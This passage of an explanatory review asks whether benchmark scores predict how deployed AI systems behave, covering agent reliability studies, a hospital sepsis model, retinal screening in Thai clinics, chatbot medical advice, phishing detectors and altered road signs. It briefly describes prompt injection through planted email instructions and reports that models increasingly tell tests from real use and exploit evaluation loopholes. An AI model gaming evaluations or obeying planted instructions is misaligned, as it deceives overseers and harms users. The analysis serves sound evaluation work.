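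The study covers natural variation and accidental faults and deliberately leaves out adversarial attacks, so a high score is no evidence that an agent will ignore instructions planted in an email. The score also doesn't predict the number of failures per thousand tasks. Rabanser and colleagues explain that the classical calculation of that rate needs an operational profile, and nobody can yet list the web pages, tools and requests that a general agent will encounter. They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, and another scaffold might give different results.

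### An almost solved benchmark

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents that solve nearly every task still have reliability problems. In their corrected version of CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and the next four solved 38.

The researchers ran five of the agents five more times each. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, which supports the idea that reliability increases with capability, though the sample was small. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and none was better than random guessing at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their confidence fell as more commands failed along the way, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to success. On τ-bench,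 by contrast, Rabanser and colleagues found most agents badly overconfident.

Agents with equal accuracy can also fail on different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds. It failed seven tasks with each scaffold, but only one task was the same, so the results differed on 12 tasks. Each scaffold was run only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

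Nadgir and colleagues also built a set of 19 tasks from a different mix of fields, including physics and engineering. Average accuracy for the 12 agents that took both tests fell only from 94% to 91%, but their scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated. One task is worth 2.6 percentage points on the first test and 5.3 on the second, so chance could reorder agents this close together. Accuracy on the first test still gave a fair idea of how well these agents would do in new fields, but it no longer predicted which would do best.

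### Whether capability makes reliability measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two imperfect agents with the same accuracy may fail in different ways, one on a fixed set of tasks that its owner can learn to avoid and the other unpredictably. They accept the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway, and that measuring reliability separately is a waste of effort, only for an agent that never fails, since it would be perfectly consistent and could be certain of every answer. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 support their argument.

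A weaker form of the objection, that people may tolerate unpredictable failures once they are rare enough, is harder to answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan take it seriously in *New Paper*, but they think that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubted that agents based on language models were on track to reach it. They note that agents would be fully reliable within three years if the trend in their first results continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The newest models in their study date from May 2026, so it can't show whether progress has sped up since then.

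The number of failures also depends on how many tasks an agent handles. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would fail ten times a day at 99.9% accuracy and about once every ten days at 99.999%. Its owner would still need to know how serious a typical failure is, such as whether it puts a file in the wrong folder or deletes it.

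## What has gone wrong in deployed systems

How much weight adversarial tests deserve depends partly on how many failures in deployed systems come from attackers rather than from changed conditions or ordinary use. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared scores before deployment with results afterwards. Evidence on attacks is more limited and comes mainly from phishing detectors, spam filters and cars.

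### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, built a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

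A 2021 University of Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations. Only 12% of the alerts were right, and in most of those cases doctors had already given antibiotics in time. The model caught 183 patients whose antibiotics were late or missing, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

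Different patients are only part of the explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also used antibiotics as a predictor. The model could therefore score well by identifying patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, a shortcut like relying on chest tubes in X-rays. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

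Clean accuracy would not have revealed this problem, because held-out patients labelled in the same way would have produced the same misleadingly high score. Adversarial tests would not have helped either, since nobody was tampering with the records. Running the model on a hospital's own patients, with a definition that mattered to doctors, exposed the problem. A hospital can do this before switching on any alerts by running the model silently.

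A result from one hospital may not hold at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the Epic sepsis model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

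In 2022 Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own past patients, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it.

| Health system | AUC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | Share of those alerts that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26 |
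| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20 |

This time the developer's figure was reasonably accurate. The first version had an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But a hospital can't use the AUC alone to decide where to set the alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth, so its alerts weren't the most reliable even though it had the highest AUC. The AUC also depends on how predictions are counted. Michigan's was 0.82 when the researchers counted each visit once, but 0.75 when they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

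As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

### Photographs that the model would not grade

Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, so its health ministry was interested in a Google model that detects the disease in photographs of the retina. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause et al., 2019) tested the model on photographs from the national screening programme. The model found 97% of the cases that needed a referral and correctly cleared 96% of the rest. Local graders found 74% of the referral cases and correctly cleared 98% of the rest.

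These figures leave out 4,595 of the 29,943 pictures (15%), which the local grader, the model or both rejected as too poor to grade. The researchers warned that the exclusion might have inflated the results. Specialists had also checked mainly the pictures on which the model and the graders disagreed. Adjusting for that lowered the model's figure from 97% to 86% and the graders' from 74% to 61%.

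Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then watched nurses use the model in 11 Thai clinics. Its developers had designed it to reject poor pictures, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. It rejected more than a fifth of the pictures, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected pictures had to visit a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. In response, the researchers arranged for eye specialists to review rejected pictures before patients had to travel, as Beede (2020) describes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The system also had to upload each picture, and one nurse with a slow connection reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours.

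The model's earlier accuracy score was a reasonable predictor of how often it would be right in the field when it gave an answer. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine clinics and found the model 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, against 93.5% for the specialists who checked its work. But the earlier score didn't measure how often the model would give an answer. A model that rejects 20% of pictures and is right about 95% of the rest gives a correct result for 76% of all pictures (0.8 × 0.95).

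Counting the excluded 15% of pictures as failures would have given a partial warning. Tests on artificially darkened or blurred pictures might have revealed the problem with dim rooms, but an attack that alters pixels slightly would have revealed little about it. The slow connections and the burden of a needless trip could only be discovered in a clinic.

### Good advice that did not reach the patient

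With chatbots, much of the loss in performance can happen in the interaction between the model and its user. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to use one of three language models, while the others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches. The table shows how often each model mentioned at least one relevant condition.

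| Model | Given the whole scenario (%) | In conversation with a participant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

The participants did even worse in their own final answers, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The two groups did about equally well at deciding what to do next.

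Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The models also made mistakes, and two people who described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage got opposite advice. Even when a model's answers included the right condition, they usually included wrong ones too, and participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among them.

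The model that scored lowest on its own scored highest in conversation with participants, but the conversation scores had margins of error of about six points, so the reversal may be chance. Two tests without human participants also failed to predict the results. Scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. When a language model played the patient, the results were better than those of real participants and only weakly related to them. Adversarial tests would not have helped either, since the participants were trying to get good advice.

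OpenAI's method of replaying logged conversations would probably have caught part of this problem, because real messages leave out details just as the participants' did. But a replay that stops after one reply can't show whether the person understood or followed the advice; only a trial with people can. This trial used role-play instead of real illness, and its models are old by 2026 standards. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details.

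Even a trial in deployment can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that physicians who reviewed visits to clinics run by the company Penda in Kenya found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had a language-model assistant. A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics to see whether their treatment failed within 14 days. According to ReachMD, it failed for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without, which is not a significant difference, although clinicians' decisions improved. If the groups were equal in size, the difference has a margin of error of at least 0.6 points, so the trial doesn't rule out that the assistant reduces failures by up to a fifth.

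Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the general point as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the setting, including the users. In their example, a model answers medical questions directly in one product, but in another its instructions make it ask about allergies and current medicines first. Testing M alone can't reveal this difference. None of the 16 benchmarks they examined scored whether an answer helps the user check it, and Bean's participants badly needed that help.

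The argument proves that a model's score doesn't determine how a product behaves. The score could still be a useful predictor if S and C vary little between products or affect all models alike. Vishwarupe and colleagues give some evidence that the effects differ between models. They found that the same instruction to help users check answers raised one model to the top score on that quality and had no effect on another.

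### What attackers do

Most research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who uses the model's gradient to compute the best alteration. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that came from an adversarial example. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fake websites.

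In July 2022 alone, a deployed phishing detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages, which went to human experts. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the fraudsters had used decades-old tricks. A test on newly collected phishing pages would have given better warning of these problems than clean accuracy on old pages or a gradient attack.

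However, this sample is biased against finding sophisticated attacks because it contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A fully successful attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so nobody would have passed it to an expert. The researchers say that they can't prove attackers don't use gradients. Four years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack on systems that detect network intrusions, and notes that outsiders normally can't see the model's gradients.

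Real attackers also have to beat more than a model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones, which don't necessarily use machine learning, stop most attacks. Suppose the first three layers each independently stop 80% of spam, and an attack fools the model in the fourth layer 90% of the time. The attack would succeed 90% of the time in a test of the model alone, but only about 0.7% of the time (0.2³ × 0.9) against the whole system.

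Research also seldom accounts for the time attackers spend. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible, the winners needed 320 attempts but were the last of the top four teams to submit. The third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker with little time might prefer the third-placed team's approach. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found only three that gave any cost in money.

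All this predates the widespread use of agents, which are easier to attack with simple methods. Planting instructions in an email requires little expertise and no gradients, and about 3% of attempts succeeded in the public competition on such attacks. Attackers' preference for simple methods is therefore a reason to doubt that scores from gradient attacks on images predict how models hold up in deployment, but agents remain exposed to attack.

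### Stop signs and real cars

Researchers have reported high success rates for altered road signs against their own models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four recent cars from leading brands. Each attack aims to make a car miss a stop sign or a speed limit sign. Like outsiders, the researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they prepared the attacks on public models and hoped they would carry over.

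The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, public model, sign and car, each tried three times. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when attacks prepared on one model were tried on another. Both successes were on the same car's recognition of stop signs, a serious weakness that the 6.67% average obscures. One came from the attack with the lowest reported rate, 18.9%, while the attack with the highest, 89.8%, failed on every car. The published rates would have misled someone choosing a car, because they were too high for most combinations and too low for the two that worked.

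Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even when the researchers hid it for a minute. An attack that hides a sign must then succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are k such moments and the attack succeeds at each with independent probability p, then

chance of hiding a real sign = pᵏ

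chance of making the car see a false one = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5 and k = 10, the first is 0.1% and the second is 99.9%. Averaging over single video frames would give 50% for both.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed to resist had it. The tests also took place on sunny afternoons at 5 miles an hour, with only three runs per combination. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row about once in 20 tries, so some of the 28 attack failures may have been due to chance.

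### What incident records leave out

It would be convenient to settle the argument by counting incidents. But a failure enters a public record only if someone notices it and then reports it, so

recorded incidents = failures × share noticed × share of those reported

If AI systems made 10,000 harmful errors through gradual loss of accuracy and 0.1% were recorded, the record would contain 10 of them. If attackers also succeeded 50 times and 40% of those attacks were recorded, it would contain 20 attacks. Attacks would then look twice as common as errors, even though there were 200 times as many errors.

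Gradual loss of accuracy is hard to notice because single cases seldom reveal it. Doctors also miss sepsis without a model, so a case the alarm missed doesn't look like a software failure. Only a review of tens of thousands of hospitalizations showed that one sepsis model was missing two thirds of cases. Attacks tend to become public when they succeed and someone loses money or data. Most failed attempts leave no public record, though calculating a success rate would require counting them.

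Records can also undercount attacks. A thief who copies data quietly may never appear in them, and companies have reasons not to publicise a breach. Some recorded attacks aren't crimes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice. These cases show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone else would want to carry it out.

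The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for crimes committed with AI, such as scams and blackmail. These harms are well documented, but systematic data on how common or severe they are remain limited. The report also finds that testing before release has become less dependable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release, when developers would have to rely on incident reports to find them.

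Such reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but estimating how often it happens requires a sample of all uses, including those nobody complained about, as in the Michigan review.
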